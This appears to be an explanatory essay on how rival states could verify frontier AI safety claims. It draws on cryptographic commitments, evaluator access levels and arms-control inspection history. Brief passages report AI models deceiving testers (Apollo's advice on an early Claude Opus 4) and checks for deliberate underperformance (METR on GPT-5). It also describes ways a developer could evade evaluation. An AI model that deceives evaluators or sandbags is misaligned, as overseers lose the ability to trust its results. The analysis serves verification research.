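# How rival states could verify each other's frontier AI safety claims without access to the models

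## What a rival would have to check

Verification means checking whether another party's statement is true, or whether that party has kept a promise. In arms control, the statements concern warheads, missiles and chemical stocks. In frontier AI, they concern the most advanced AI models: how a developer trained them, which tests it ran, what the results were and where the models now run. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) applies two terms from computer security to states. The Prover makes a safety claim and holds the secret model. The Verifier, a rival state or a body acting for it, checks the claim. The most important pair in 2026 is the United States and China, and either could take either role.

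There is no single definition of a frontier model. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, applies the term to general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones on many tasks. *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), applies it to models whose performance is no more than a year behind the best. A threshold that moves with the best models suits a fast-changing field, but a model can drop out of the category while keeping whatever made it dangerous.

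Rivals need verification because a state that restrains itself alone can end up worse off. Baker and colleagues point out that a state that takes burdensome precautions may still face the same hazards from its rival's systems, and will also have weakened its own AI industry. Any state can easily claim that its models are safe, so the claim alone gives a rival little reason to relax.

### Weights and evaluations

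A trained AI model is stored as a large file of numbers called weights. Training adjusts these numbers over months of processing on thousands of specialised chips until the model performs well. Both the processing and the chips are called compute. Anyone who copies the file has the model without paying to train it.

A state will not show a rival its model's weights mainly because the rival could copy them. Baker and colleagues count weights and training algorithms as an AI company's core property, because possessing them brings a direct economic benefit and perhaps one day a strategic one. At least two frontier companies have already had AI research secrets stolen. Many safeguards, such as filters on questions and answers, are in software around the model, and Brundage and colleagues note that a thief can run stolen weights without them. A list of data centres is far less sensitive, and the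 United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. Secrecy is not an obstacle with an open-weight model, because anyone can download and test its weights.

An evaluation tests a model's capabilities, such as whether it can write working attack code, or its propensities, such as how often it deceives its user. Typically a tester gives the model a set of questions or tasks, and a program or an expert marks the answers.

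### An invented example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that States A and B have agreed that a model must score below 20% on a 500-question test that B wrote about hazardous biological knowledge. A declares that its model M scored below that limit. If the claim is true, M answered at most 99 questions correctly.

A will not show B the weights, and B will keep its questions secret. If A saw the questions, it could train M to fail exactly those 500 and leave the rest of M's knowledge intact. The list would also give A a fair idea of which steps in making a biological weapon B's specialists consider hard.

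The test should ask for short written answers, which a program can mark against a key, rather than use multiple choice. With four options per question, blind guessing would get about 125 of the 500 questions right, and the chance of getting fewer than 100 right would be under 0.5%. A model that passed by scoring below 100 would therefore look as if it had failed deliberately.

A has declared only M's score on these 500 questions, which is narrower than M's ability. If the questions are a random draw from a larger pool and M got 90 right (18%), the usual 95% confidence interval for its success rate on the whole pool runs from about 14.6% to 21.4%. M might therefore exceed the limit on a new draw of questions even if A reported the score truthfully.

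### Fixing a secret without showing it

Each side can at least stop the other from switching files partway through by using a commitment, a short code that fixes a file's content at a given time without revealing it. The simplest kind uses a hash function, a public procedure that turns a file of any size into a short string, 256 bits long in the widely used SHA-256 standard. The same file always gives the same string, but changing even one digit of the file gives a completely different one. The scheme relies on it being practically impossible to recover the file from the string or to find a second file with the same string.

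In the example A would proceed like this. It picks a long random number *r*, joins it to the weight file *W*, and publishes

$$c = H(r \,\|\, W)$$

where *H* is the hash function and the bars mean "joined to". Later, equipment that both sides trust loads *r* and a weight file, recomputes the string and compares it with *c*. If the two match, this is the file A committed to. B does the same with its questions before the test begins.

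The random number stops B from guessing A's score. If A committed to its score alone, B could hash all 501 possible scores, from 0 to 500, and see which one matched.

A commitment only locks in a particular file, so A could follow the procedure correctly and still commit to a weaker model than the one it uses. Much of the difficulty also lies in finding equipment that both sides trust, since each side suspects the other's machines.

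### Degrees of access

Between seeing nothing and holding the weights there are several intermediate arrangements, and each has its own price in secrets.

The lowest level is the published report. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, relies partly on such reports. According to *Trust but Verify* (2026), from the AI governance research centre GovAI, the law lets companies design their own risk practices, requires them to disclose the evidence behind those practices, and gives government bodies powers to check. A foreign rival could read the disclosures but would not have those powers, so it would learn only what the Prover chose to write down.

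The next method is to question the model through an interface. The tester sends prompts and reads the answers, sometimes with the model's written reasoning, while the weights stay on the developer's servers. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) calls this black-box access. It can be quite informative, especially if the developer also supplies a version trained without refusals, so that the tester can tell whether the model lacks a capability or is refusing to use it. But a tester can try only a small fraction of the possible prompts, and the method has proved unreliable at finding backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only in response to a particular trigger. Baker and colleagues add that if the interface is simply the public product, a dishonest developer might recognise the tester from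 the prompts or the network address and serve special answers.

Supervised testing goes further. Testers may see the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word, watch its internal activity, or retrain it on data they choose, all through a controlled interface or on the developer's premises. Charnock and colleagues call partial access of this kind grey-box and full access white-box. Retraining is especially useful because it can draw out abilities that ordinary prompting misses. Supervised testing also leaks more information about the model. A tester may work out its size and architecture from the probabilities alone, and possibly some of its weights from its internal activity and training signals. Charnock and colleagues consider leaks unlikely and manageable with confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts and escorts. That seems reasonable for a commercial auditor, but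 it does not apply to a rival's intelligence service, which would probably use the visit to collect this information.

With the most access, the Verifier receives the weights and tests them on its own machines. It could then run any evaluation it liked, but it would also have a copy of the model.

Deep access alone does not remove the need to trust the host. Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four levels by how much deception they can withstand. At the lowest level, auditors test through an interface for a few weeks and take the company's statements largely at face value. An audit at the highest level has to hold up against a well-resourced party that exploits every chance to cheat. They call this level "treaty-grade" and connect it with US-China cooperation. In January 2026 they judged it infeasible, and guessed that it could become feasible in late 2027 if large investments began soon.

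### Four questions inside one claim

A's declaration about M sounds like a single claim. To rely on it, B needs answers to four questions:

1. Did A run the stated test and report the result truly?
2. Is the tested model the one in use?
3. Does A have models or chips that it has not declared?
4. Does the result mean that M is safe?

The division between declared and undeclared activity comes from Baker and colleagues. In their framework, the Prover declares its large stocks of AI chips and what it uses them for, preferably in a way that keeps the content confidential. The Verifier must then establish that the declared uses obey the rules and that there are no other uses. If both are true, every large-scale use of compute obeys the rules. The Verifier therefore has to look for declared uses that are falsely described, declared uses that are honestly described but break the rules, and undeclared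 uses in known or hidden data centres.

The framework implies that a state that cheats will do so where its rival is least likely to catch it. If B would catch a false test score nine times in ten but a hidden data centre only three times in ten, A would build the data centre. B's chance of detection would then be about three in ten, however much it spent on checking test scores. Baker and colleagues therefore propose six largely independent layers of checks, ranging from features inside chips to national intelligence.

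**The test and its result.** B would have to check that the score came from running the committed weight file on the committed questions and marking the answers with the agreed program, because A could mark its own answers generously, discard runs it disliked, or leave on a filter that blocks biology questions. This is probably the most tractable of the four questions, since all the inputs are files. Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, describes how one party can run agreed code on its private data and let the other confirm that the result is valid without seeing the data. The UN Scientific Advisory Board outlines a version in which one party keeps the model private, the other keeps the test private, and each learns only the final result. The Board adds that present hardware would probably not protect confidentiality against every attack a state could mount.

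**The model in use.** MIRI's *Summary* (2026), from a research institute that warns of human extinction from AI, raises the possibility of submitting a weaker model for the test. The tested model can also differ from the one in use without any bad intent. Brundage and colleagues observe that developers keep portfolios of models, including versions for particular customers and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An accurate audit of the best-behaved model can still be misleading. Even with identical weights, a new tool or a looser filter can change what the system will do. B therefore has to check, month after month, that the answers from A's data centres come from the tested file and, to some extent, from the same surrounding software.

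**Undeclared models and chips.** Everything A has declared about M may be true while A trains a stronger model at a site B doesn't know about, and no test of M would reveal it. The framework of Baker and colleagues covers only work on the scale of thousands of high-end chips running for several months. It can miss smaller jobs, and they concede that a frontier model may be dangerous even without mass deployment.

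**Safety.** Suppose B is satisfied on everything else and knows that M, the only model of its kind that A has, scored 18%. B still does not know whether M is safe, and cryptography does not help it find out. Baker and colleagues say that even a perfectly verified score needs a separate analysis of whether the rule addresses the danger that prompted it. The 500 questions may be poorly chosen. M may do better with a search engine or after some retraining, and a biology test does not measure cyberattack skills. Brundage and colleagues stress that the worst behaviour testers find is only a lower limit on the worst the model could do, so a bad result is stronger evidence than a good one. MIRI adds that in 2026 models' abilities are still growing faster than evaluators' capacity to test them.

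### Three approaches to checking

The Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a paper on cooperation between the two countries, on 24 November 2026. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) sort the available methods into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification, and present them as complementary ways to check sufficiently concrete claims. They say the mechanisms vary in maturity, and want further research and testing, along with talks with public authorities and industry, before anyone settles on an arrangement.

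Judging by their names, oversight relies on people, through audits, inspections and staff interviews. Proof relies on mathematics and on records that are hard to falsify. Infrastructure relies on the chips and data centres that do the computing. The UN Scientific Advisory Board has a similar list of human-led audits, software mechanisms and hardware mechanisms, with whistleblower protection as a separate item. These categories overlap. For example, a test inside a sealed processor depends on hardware to protect secrets and on a digital signature to convince the other side.

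Interest in the proof-based approach extends beyond Western authors. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University in Beijing, Dong calls for rigorous evaluation of a model's most troubling capabilities before release, and points out that cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing anything about the weights. In the invented example, such a proof could establish M's score. To find a hidden data centre, B would still need inspectors, informants or some account of where A's chips are.

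## What arms-control inspection teaches about checking secrets

Inspectors who check a weapons plant for banned weapons also learn what else it makes, how well it runs and where the guards stand. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this side effect is the main obstacle to arms control. An arms race is expensive, so both sides should prefer to agree on its likely outcome and save the money. Fear of secret cheating only partly explains why they rarely do, because a state could prove its compliance by letting its rival look everywhere. According to the paper, states refuse to allow this because the rival could use what it saw against them.

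### Transparency against security

In Coe and Vaynman's model, the Prover promises not to arm and the Verifier makes concessions in return. In every period the Prover can cheat, at a cost *k*. The attempt succeeds with probability λ, and if it fails, the Verifier notices it with probability τ. The Prover keeps its promise only if

$$\delta\,[\lambda + \tau(1-\lambda)]\,S \;\ge\; \delta\lambda G - k$$

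Here *S* is the total value the two sides save by avoiding conflict, *G* is the Prover's gain from having the new weapon compared with its position under punishment, and δ, a little below 1, discounts the next period. The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat. The left-hand side is the largest reward the Verifier could offer for compliance, multiplied by the chance that a Prover who cheats will lose it.

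The Verifier must notice a larger share of failed cheating attempts when cheating can succeed faster. For example, with invented values of δ = 0.95, *S* = 4, *G* = 12 and *k* = 0.5, it needs to notice only 8% of failed attempts if cheating has a 10% chance of success in each period. It needs to notice 34% if the chance is 20%, and 67% if the chance is 30%.

If spies and satellites already reveal enough about compliance, the rivals can sign an agreement without inspectors. Otherwise, the Prover has to admit inspectors, who must not learn so much that the Verifier would do better by breaking the agreement and exploiting what it knows. An agreement with inspections is therefore possible only if the access needed to check compliance is no greater than the access the Prover can safely give. Coe and Vaynman also show that if inspection revealed only whether the Prover was complying, a deal would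 always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat.

The trade-off is worse for weapons that are small, quick to make or similar to civilian goods, since these need more intrusive checks. It is also worse if the same building holds other secrets. For example, inspectors can check a ban on producing nuclear explosive material by visiting reactors and enrichment plants, which are large and few. To check a ban on turning that material into weapons, they would need to visit many military bases, because the work is small in scale and easy to disguise as testing of conventional explosives.

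Iraq is the clearest historical case. Saddam Hussein's government had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspections. Almost every visit it obstructed concerned the presidential palaces or the Special Security Office, which had hidden the weapons programmes and also protected Saddam. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.

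Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build, usually in open shipyards. They did not limit aircraft, because the same factories could make civilian and military planes. Checking aircraft would have required inspectors, and Britain feared they would discover how low its military stocks had run. During the Cold War, talks on a missile freeze failed in 1964, but the similar SALT I talks succeeded a few years later, after satellite surveillance had improved.

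Coe and Vaynman's cases come from arms races that account for almost two-fifths of the world's military spending over two centuries. But they cover only a handful of negotiations, which Coe and Vaynman chose themselves, and politicians who dislike a treaty for other reasons can cite the risk of spying instead. Uppsala University (2026) reports that nearly 40% of all arms control agreements have no oversight, and calls this a political choice. Some of these agreements are probably like the naval treaties, where rivals could see enough without visiting.

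The argument applies only partly to AI. Its underlying model assumes that enough access makes detection certain. That may be true of chips in a known building, but testers with full access to an AI model can still miss what it can do. The argument also assumes that successful cheating becomes public at once, because a state with a new weapon wants its rival to know. A state whose new AI finds holes in its rival's software might gain more by keeping quiet. A copied weight file is also useful the same day, while what a missile inspector learns is mostly useful in a later conflict. However, unlike Iraq's palaces, much of what an AI developer wants to hide is data, which cryptographic proofs can sometimes protect.

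### Three inspections or seven

The attempt to ban all nuclear tests shows how two governments bargain over access. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. According to TIME's *Test Ban Chronology*, the Soviet Union offered three visits a year in August 1960, compared with the 20 that the United States suggested. By February 1963 the United States had come down to seven, and the Soviet Union was offering two or three.

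Part of the gap came from a misunderstanding. The U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* describes informal conversations in 1962 between the American negotiator Arthur Dean and a Soviet deputy foreign minister, with no interpreter present. The Soviets came away believing Washington would accept two to four inspections, but Dean maintained that he had mentioned eight to ten.

The figures of three and seven visits were both political judgements about how much uncertainty a government could accept. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an essay on what arms control can teach AI negotiators, stresses that neither came from a seismic expert. As an invented example, suppose seismologists cannot explain 100 tremors in a year, five of them are secret tests, and inspectors choose sites at random. Three visits would have a 14% chance of finding at least one test, seven would have a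 31% chance, and 20 would have a 68% chance. If better instruments cut the list to 20 tremors, including the same five tests, three visits would have a 60% chance. Better information from outside can therefore improve the chance of detection more than a few extra visits would, and it exposes fewer of the host's secrets.

Soviet leaders showed interest in automatic seismic stations, or "black boxes", but Kennedy replied that the two or three on offer were far too few. The U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* records that on 15 July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew even the two or three inspections he had proposed. That summer's treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, where neither side insisted on inspectors. Underground tests stayed legal and became routine, according to the National Security Archive, an American collection of declassified documents.

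### Counting weapons without seeing inside them

In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the Soviet Union and the United States agreed to eliminate a class of land-based missiles and to admit each other's inspectors. The missiles sat on mobile launchers and could move at night, so satellites could not keep count of them. Coe and Vaynman recount that the United States first proposed inspections of almost any missile facility at any time, then decided it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its own plants on those terms. The negotiators settled on narrower inspections, including permanent monitoring of one plant in each country.

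American inspectors watched a missile plant at Votkinsk, near the Urals. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, up to 30 inspectors could live beside the plant and watch its exits day and night for up to 13 years, but they could not go inside. The plant still assembled a permitted missile, the SS-25, whose first stage closely resembled that of the banned SS-20. The second stage was 3.07 metres long on the SS-25 and 2.87 metres on the SS-20. Inspectors measured and weighed railcars big enough to carry a missile, and used an X-ray machine called CargoScan to measure the second stage through its canister. Eight times a year they could also choose a missile and have its canister opened. Soviet inspectors kept a similar watch on a former rocket motor plant in Utah.

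New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia that took effect in February 2011, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* describes up to 18 short-notice inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight at sites with only non-deployed ones. At a missile base, inspectors picked one missile and counted its warheads. The host could cover the warheads, but the number had to remain visible. Every missile and bomber carried a unique identifier, which made it harder to hide a spare missile or count one twice. Russia had to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuelled missile left Votkinsk. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits*, the negotiators even specified that inspectors could bring flashlights and two rolls of adhesive tape.

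If a state secretly overloaded 70 of its 700 missiles, inspectors who checked ten at random in a year would have about a 65% chance of finding at least one of the 70. If it overloaded only seven, the chance would be about 10%. Inspections on this scale can deter large violations, but they will miss most small ones. Governments accepted that because a few extra warheads hardly change the balance between arsenals of 1,550, but one undeclared frontier model might considerably change the balance of power between rival states.

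The United States and Russia paused New START inspections in 2020 because of COVID-19, and had not resumed them when the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. The Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink* dates Russia's formal notice of suspension to 28 February 2023, after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* reports that American agencies continued to judge Russian compliance by their own means. The agencies found no large-scale breach, but thought Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for parts of 2024. The same analysis calls it implausible that American, Russian or Chinese inspectors will visit one another's territory in the near future.

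### Hiding unrelated secrets from inspectors

Inspecting for chemical weapons is harder than inspecting missiles, because ordinary factories handle many of the same substances and have trade secrets to protect. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets any member demand a "challenge inspection" of a site in another member's territory. Under the convention's rules for "managed access", the host must make every reasonable effort to show that it is complying, but it may protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons.

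The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* lists ways for a host state to protect secrets during an inspection. The host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may restrict the analysis of samples to whether certain chemicals are present, or ask the inspectors to choose a given number of buildings at random instead of entering all of them. If it refuses full access, it must offer another way to answer the inspectors' question.

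The host may also keep inspectors outside for up to 108 hours after they reach the country. Traces of chemical agents and their breakdown products can remain in pipes and soil for much longer, but a data centre operator could delete a model or move it abroad within those 108 hours. Managed access would therefore work for AI only if the Prover had already committed to records it could not later rewrite.

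No state has ever requested a challenge inspection of another. The OPCW, which administers the convention, confirms in its *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) that there had been no requests since 1997. Members have asked for other missions, in Syria and elsewhere. Preparations for a challenge inspection are also incomplete. In May 2025, 51 members had not named an entry point for inspectors and 107 had not registered any radio frequencies for them. The United States accused Iran of violations without requesting a challenge inspection. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies, an American research institute, feared that disuse would end the procedure's credibility. Accusers have reasons to hesitate, since finding nothing would embarrass them and choosing the right site could reveal how they knew where to look.

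The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectorate, and negotiations to add one collapsed in 2001. Daley links the collapse to disputes over commercial secrets, defensive research and export controls. The technology made those disputes harder to settle, since the same fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, often in a factory full of valuable processes. AI chips are about as versatile, but large clusters of them are easier to find because they need a great deal of power, cooling and networking.

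### Distrust of the other side's instruments

Instruments can replace visual inspection, but then both sides have to trust the instruments. A 1974 treaty limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about how to measure the force of a blast. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, each country used its own instruments to measure a test on the other's territory, in Nevada on 17 August and at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. The American method used a cable in a hole near the device. The shock wave crushed the cable from the bottom up, and the speed at which it shortened gave the explosion's force. After the experiment the governments agreed on verification rules, and the treaty took effect in 1990.

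CargoScan caused more trouble. Soviet officials had questioned the American machine's tape storage, operating procedures and X-ray safety. On 1 March 1990, the Federation of American Scientists recounts, they refused to let it scan a missile leaving Votkinsk. The Americans kept the railcar under watch in a shed for eight days, until Soviet officials took it away unscanned. Two more missiles followed. The US Secretary of State protested to his Soviet counterpart, experts from both capitals spent five days at the plant, and by the end of the month they had agreed on changes that let the scans begin. American officials were suspicious too, and inspected Soviet monitoring buildings at the airport when they arrived in the United States, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

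The same distrust becomes acute with warheads. The pattern of gamma rays and neutrons that a warhead gives off can help confirm that it is genuine, but it also reveals details of the design. An information barrier is a box that takes the measurement, compares it with an agreed standard and shows only a green or a red light. The inspector will suspect that a box built by the host always shows green, while the host will suspect that a box built by the inspector stores or transmits the measurement. Either side could settle its doubts by taking the box apart after use, but by then the box may contain the secret. It helps if the two sides build several boxes together and dismantle a few at random, but they might still miss a well-hidden flaw in a chip.

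In *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, Glaser, Barak and Goldston object that information barriers make an inspection much more complex. The host has to certify that the equipment leaks nothing, the inspector has to authenticate that it gives true readings, and every added component makes both jobs harder.

### Matching warheads without measuring them

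*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Barak, Glaser and Goldston, 2014) proposes a measurement that never records the secret. The proposal borrows from the zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. Philippe, Barak and Glaser (2015) trace the idea to the computer scientists Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff in the 1980s.

The method compares a test item with a reference warhead that both sides accept as genuine, perhaps one that the inspector has picked from a deployed missile. It uses bubble detectors, small containers of gel in which a passing neutron can leave a visible bubble. It works like this:

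1. The host works out, for each detector position, how many bubbles *m* a beam of neutrons would produce after passing through a genuine warhead.
2. In private, the host loads each detector with *N* − *m* bubbles, where *N* is a number both sides know. This is the negative of the warhead's image. The host prepares one set of detectors for the reference warhead and another for the test item.
3. The inspector decides at random which set goes behind which item.
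4. The beam passes through both items and adds its bubbles to the detectors.
5. The inspector counts them.

If the test item matches the reference, every detector in both sets reads (*N* − *m*) + *m* = *N*. In the published simulation, *N* was 5,000. The host preloads 3,500 bubbles where a genuine warhead should produce 1,500, and 4,600 where it should produce 400. Both positions end at 5,000, so the inspector sees a uniform image. If a fake lets through enough neutrons to produce 2,000 bubbles instead of 1,500, the detector at that position reads 5,500.

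Neutron counts vary randomly around their average. A count that averages 5,000 has a standard deviation of about 71, the square root of 5,000, so an excess of 500 is about seven standard deviations and very unlikely to be chance. If the host loaded exactly 3,500 bubbles, all the variation in the total would come from the 1,500 that the beam added, and the inspector could work out that secret number from the size of the variation over repeated measurements. The host therefore has to let the preload vary as a natural neutron count would, so that the total varies by the same amount at every position, whatever *m* is.

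A dishonest host could load one set with the negative of the fake, so that the fake also produced a flat image. But the inspector chooses where each set goes, so half the time that set will end up behind the genuine warhead and expose the fraud. After *n* independent rounds, the chance of catching the host is 1 − 1/2ⁿ, or about 97% for five rounds; Glaser and Goldston (2015) give the figure as 95%. The host also has its own reason to be honest, since a mismatched image would reveal information about the items to the inspector.

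*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) reports a laboratory test that used steel and aluminium cubes in different arrangements in place of warheads. The detectors, which contained no electronics, could confirm that two objects were identical without revealing their shape or composition. *Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads* (2016), from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, describes another way to scramble the measurement physically, also without electronics or software. Both methods reduce the need to trust a computer, but neither establishes whether the reference warhead is genuine. A host that got a dummy accepted as the reference could pass off any number of identical dummies.

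The corresponding step for AI is much easier, because comparing hashes is enough to match two weight files. Finding a standard to compare them with is harder, because nobody has a reference copy of a safe model, whereas a genuine warhead can serve as the standard for others of its type. Later zero-knowledge methods for AI therefore try to prove something about what a model did, such as its score on a test.

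### Why AI may be harder

Daley argues that in AI these difficulties make one another worse. He imagines an agreement under which the United States and China declare in advance every training run above a set amount of compute, and a joint technical body checks records of chip use. The Prover limits the records because it fears what its rival could learn from them, which leaves the Verifier less certain. Better analysis software, itself a form of AI, can find both more cheating and more secrets in the same data. Even totals of chip use might show how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's chips are. Since a rival can store the records, the Prover also has to worry about what software will find in them years later.

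Politics adds to the pressure. During the test-ban talks, opponents pointed out that a state could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavern. This was a real possibility, but it depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and engineering, and opponents could choose the most alarming ones. Daley expects critics of AI limits to do the same, using any remaining doubt to demand a stricter standard. Meeting that standard would require more access, which would revive the fear of espionage.

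Daley does not measure how strong this cycle is, and it need not continue indefinitely. If each new demand for access is smaller than the last, the two sides will eventually settle. The INF negotiators even moved from inspections almost anywhere to narrower ones that both governments could accept. But the length of the SS-20 missile did not change during their talks. In AI, more efficient training changes what a given amount of compute can produce, and a model can gain abilities by using more compute when it answers, without a new training run. A threshold that is adequate when negotiators agree on it could therefore be out of date before the first inspection.

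His main remedy is "filterability", which means that monitoring equipment should separate the answer about compliance from all other information, and that the Prover should be able to check what the Verifier collected, kept and passed on. He admits that nobody has shown this is possible for frontier compute against a hostile state. He also wants experts from both sides to test ways of cheating, under conditions agreed in advance, before governments harden their positions. The Group of Scientific Experts is a precedent. It spent two decades developing and testing ideas that later went into the verification system of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. None of this would persuade a state that expected a lead in AI to bring lasting dominance, because that state would have little reason to warn its rival.

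Models also differ from warheads in ways that undermine the old methods of counting. Gates and serial numbers worked at Votkinsk because a missile could be in only one place at a time. A weight file can be in a hundred places at once, and every copy has the same hash. Stored copies emit no radiation and need no special building, and they can run on any sufficiently powerful set of chips, including rented ones in a third country. A routine update and a forbidden round of retraining both change the hash, so the Verifier cannot tell from a new hash which one occurred. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* draws a related contrast with the INF Treaty, under which a physical measurement could distinguish the banned missile from the permitted one, whereas no comparable measurement can confirm what a model will do.

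Like missiles, chips and data centres are physical objects that inspectors can count. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) concludes that for AI development on thousands of specialised chips, preparation could reduce the problems of verification to a level that nuclear arms control has managed before. States would need affordable ways to check hardware without exposing what runs on it. They would also need to set up an incomplete inspection system early, with the legal powers and precedents to expand it quickly if political will appeared. As some indication of how long this can take, 25 years passed between Khrushchev's withdrawal of his offer of three inspections and the arrival of the first American inspectors at Votkinsk.

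## Outside evaluators and the access they get

Frontier developers already let outsiders test their secret models. The testers mostly come from the developer's own country or a friendly one, and the developer usually decides what they see.

### Who tests, and on what terms

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are taxpayer-funded government bodies. Both began testing models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. In late 2024, under earlier names, they published joint results for Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Government testers can use classified knowledge of weapons to help judge whether a model's answer about a pathogen is actually dangerous, but a rival will see them as part of the opposing state.

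Apollo Research, a private group founded in London, tests whether models deceive their users or secretly pursue their own aims. In 2025 it advised Anthropic against releasing an early version of Claude Opus 4 because the model deceived so often in its tests. Anthropic published that advice when it released the finished model.

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, measures how well AI models can work alone and what could go wrong if they did. It raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it does not depend on fees from the companies it examines. But its research relies on those companies for access and free usage; METR names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators need, among other qualities, independence, which it defines as holding no shares in the company and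 not depending on it financially or operationally. METR is clearly financially independent, but its operational independence is doubtful because a developer that disliked its findings could stop giving it access.

In China the state plays a larger part. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, describes a system of mandatory registration and testing, with technical standards written by experts from industry, universities and government. The early rules mainly covered the information that AI spreads online, so a model's registration is probably weak evidence of what it knows about weapons. Chinese researchers do test for such dangers. In 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation, published tests of leading models, including American ones, and reported that none had crossed their "red lines".

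The right to publish varies even between projects by the same evaluator. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten business days of access to the model through an interface and could see the model's reasoning. It relied mainly on material from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR took no payment, and Anthropic could edit METR's summary. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed that review, but it removed nothing.

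METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR more direct access and more editorial independence than earlier evaluations had. The companies could decide which non-public evidence appeared in the public version, but according to METR they had no editorial control.

All these arrangements rely to some extent on the developer's word. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it used AI to review the model's reasoning and concluded that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) adds that OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" increased its confidence that the results were not misleading. An American nonprofit can reasonably give weight to such answers, because a company caught lying would have to answer to its customers, staff and perhaps a court. A Chinese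 ministry has less reason to trust them, particularly if it suspects that the American government approved false answers.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

In its deepest published investigation of a single company, METR examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters to a rival because a developer whose models improve their successors could pull ahead quickly. The work ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is about half a year of one person's work. METR again took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free usage.

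The team interviewed about 15 employees and examined staffing data, employee surveys and benchmark scores for released and unreleased models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR as saying that the team also saw figures on each stage of training and forecasts for a future model. The team did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

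For its main measurement, METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny reports that METR found the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimated ratio ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method used to analyse the benchmarks, and that it was 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Most of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier research work.

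Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep out confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still state its main conclusions and list the kinds of evidence it could not discuss. It added that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

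Readers outside Anthropic therefore have to trust METR's judgement, and a rival state would have to trust it more than most readers would. Anthropic could hardly have given a Chinese evaluator the same access, as the redactions also show. The figures that best reveal how fast a laboratory is moving can also help a competitor catch up. Coe and Vaynman found the same conflict between transparency and security in arms control, and here it affects the most useful evidence.

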